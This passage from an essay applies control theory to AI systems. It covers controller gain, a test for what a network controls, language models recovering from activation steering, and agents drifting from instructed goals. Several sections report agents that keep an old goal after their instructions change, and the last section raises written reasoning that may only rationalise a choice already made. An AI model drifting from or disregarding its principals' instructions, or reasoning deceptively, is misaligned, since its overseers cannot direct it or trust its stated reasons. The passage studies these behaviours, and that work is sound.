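| Gain | Light left on the street | Light the loop removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,010 lux | 49,990 lux |
| 99 | 1,020 lux | 98,980 lux |
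| 9,999 | 30 lux | 99,970 lux |

The effort is proportional to the error in every row. But the loop with the highest gain removes nearly all the sunlight, because even an error of 10 lux produces an enormous output. Only the weak loop responds moderately, and it controls the light poorly. Loops that people would pay for are usually strong.

The claim also fails when the loop can't reach its reference value. Suppose umbrellas can block at most 95 percent of the light, which leaves 5,000 lux. A loop whose output grows with accumulated error would order more umbrellas every hour, even though they no longer help. Vaniver acknowledged that when an error is large enough, a controller uses all the effort it has. Its power then limits its response, but that limit offers little reassurance if the system is very powerful.

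The loop can also fail when it contains an optimizer. The error might determine only how much light to remove, while a planner chooses the method. Even if that amount is proportionate to the error, the method might be disproportionate. Vaniver conceded this too, and recommended more cautious assumptions about any controller that uses optimizers to decide what to do.

Optimizers, like controllers, can respond in proportion to the error. The optimal control models of tracking minimize a total penalty, and the rule they produce sets the response to a fixed fraction of the error. An optimizer can be moderate if acting adds to its penalty.

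A simple loop doesn't destroy the sun because it is connected to umbrellas and nothing in it searches for other methods. This limit disappears once a system can come up with new kinds of action.

### Testing what a network controls

The Test for the Controlled Variable should be easier to apply to a network than to a person. Researchers can run a network many times from the same starting point, record everything inside it, and change one number at a time.

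Suppose researchers suspect that the maze network controls the mouse's distance to the cheese. Halfway down a long corridor, they move the mouse back four squares. To see what would happen if the network didn't respond, they start again, move the mouse back in the same way, and replay the moves from an undisturbed run. In the replay, the mouse ends up four squares short. If the mouse reaches the cheese when the network chooses the moves, the network has canceled the whole disturbance.

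The network would probably pass, since it chooses each move from a new picture. But it would also pass if it were controlling the distance to the corner and the cheese happened to lie on the way. Researchers therefore need a disturbance that distinguishes the two goals, such as moving the cheese into a side passage while the mouse is running. The results so far suggest the answer would vary from maze to maze.

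Researchers could then look for the loop's parts. Making a thermostat's sensor read three degrees too high leaves the room three degrees cooler, while turning the dial up three degrees leaves it three degrees warmer. Editing a perceptual signal therefore moves the controlled variable in the opposite direction from making the same edit to its reference value. To apply this test to the maze network, researchers would need a signal for the gap between mouse and cheese. As the tracking model showed, the cheese's location alone has the same effect whether it acts as a perceptual signal or a reference value.

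Such a test could be misleading for several reasons. Networks absorb many small changes to their activations even when no goal is involved, so researchers would also have to try random changes of the same size. A large edit might put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and a failure to recover might then only show that the edit had damaged it. With a language model, the disturbance also affects the text it produces, which becomes part of its input. The model might also write a correction just because people often correct themselves in its training data. As with people, passing the Test would not rule out planning.

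### A language model that returns to the question

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain simple things, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they added a fixed pattern to its activations at every word or part of a word, which pushed it toward an unrelated subject. This technique, called activation steering, acts here as a constant disturbance.

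In one example, the disturbance pushed Llama-3.3-70B toward the topic of body positions. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics, so the disturbance had not lost all its effect.

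When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 percent of its answers and improved by doing so in 3.8 percent. Four smaller models improved this way in less than 1 percent of their answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Corrections were most common at moderate steering strengths, and very strong steering led to repetitive text.

This is weak control compared with the tracking experiments, where practiced participants canceled about 97 percent of the disturbance. The model left most of its disturbed answers uncorrected. However, McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed answers that gradually returned to the subject without one.

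They also tested whether the model detects the disturbance inside itself or just reads its own text and finds that it is off topic. They gave the opening of a disturbed answer to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model, and about 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction. This is still feedback, but the loop runs through the written text, much as a driver's loop runs through the speedometer.

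It is harder to explain how the model stays on the subject afterward, while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues scored the steered model's writing under three conditions.

| Condition | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No helpful text before it | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from some internal resistance, or from the wording of the correction, which might help more than an ordinary on-topic passage. Selection may also contribute. If the researchers used only episodes in which the correction had worked, as their definition of the effect implies, the last score comes from answers they already knew were good.

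There is some evidence for an internal component. The researchers identified 26 features of the model's activations that differ between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero reduced successful corrections from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while zeroing random features did not reduce them. Most corrections still occurred, so these features are at best part of the mechanism.

Instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and successful corrections rose to 14.8 percent. The success rate per restart hardly changed. A smaller model trained on examples of self-correction also restarted more often but was no better at recovering. A loop with a higher gain would leave a smaller error, so the instructions and training seem to have increased the tendency to write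 a correction, not the strength of control.

### Drifting from a goal

A disturbance can also build up slowly. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), studied goal drift, a language model agent's tendency to depart from its instructions over time. They gave agents goals to pursue over more than 100,000 tokens while exposing them to competing goals. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required long-term adaptation and the environment worked against the goal.

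Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated one of these experiments with newer models. Each agent manages an investment fund and has instructions to maximize profit, while messages urge it to invest in companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) / total budget

An agent with 80 percent of its budget in profitable stocks and 20 percent in the others has a drift of 0.2. Because the formula uses current holdings, an agent's drift can return to zero after a mistake, which lets researchers see whether the agent corrects errors.

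Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 rounds, while the older GPT-4o-mini did. This didn't show whether the newer models could recover from drift, so Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and then had each newer model take over for another ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the models took over from the same run, so the results might differ with another run.

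In a harder version, the instructions were to reduce emissions for 32 rounds and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini played those rounds and ten more before the newer models took over. Most of the newer models recognized that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. An agent's holdings usually reflect its own purchases, but the takeover separated the two. These agents seem to have been controlling their purchases, although the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten rounds.

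The researchers also changed the goal in the instructions halfway through a run, which is like turning a thermostat's dial. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude-Sonnet-4.5 kept pursuing the old one, but a version of Claude-Sonnet-4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched. For some models, then, the instructions work as a reference value only as long as the earlier conversation agrees with them. The experiments cover models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs per condition. Model families differed enough that newer models may behave differently.

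Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose treating drift as a failure of feedback. A fast loop keeps an agent on its current goal by regularly repeating the original task and checking for departures from it. If the departures continue, a slow loop revises the goal or refers it to a person. The idea comes from Ashby, as Powers's reorganization did. It is a proposal for building agents rather than a finding about existing ones, and the takeover experiments suggest it may not be enough. Most of those agents already recognized the right goal, so repeating it might not have helped them. They also needed an accurate perception of how far their holdings were from it.

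### Plans written in text

It can be easier to tell whether an agent searches when it reasons in text. An agent that manages a fund can write down three ways to invest the budget, estimate the profit from each and choose the best. This is search in the sense used here, and anyone can read it. Reasoning in text also avoids the limit behind Vendrov's argument, because each sentence gives the model more computation before it acts. A model whose network couldn't compare three plans in one pass might compare them easily over several paragraphs.

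However, the model could have chosen a plan before writing the comparison and then added reasons for it. Researchers could check by changing one of the estimates in the text so that the second-best plan looks most profitable, then letting the model continue. If it usually switches to that plan, the written comparison affects its choice. If it keeps its original choice without identifying the altered figure, the choice was determined by something else.
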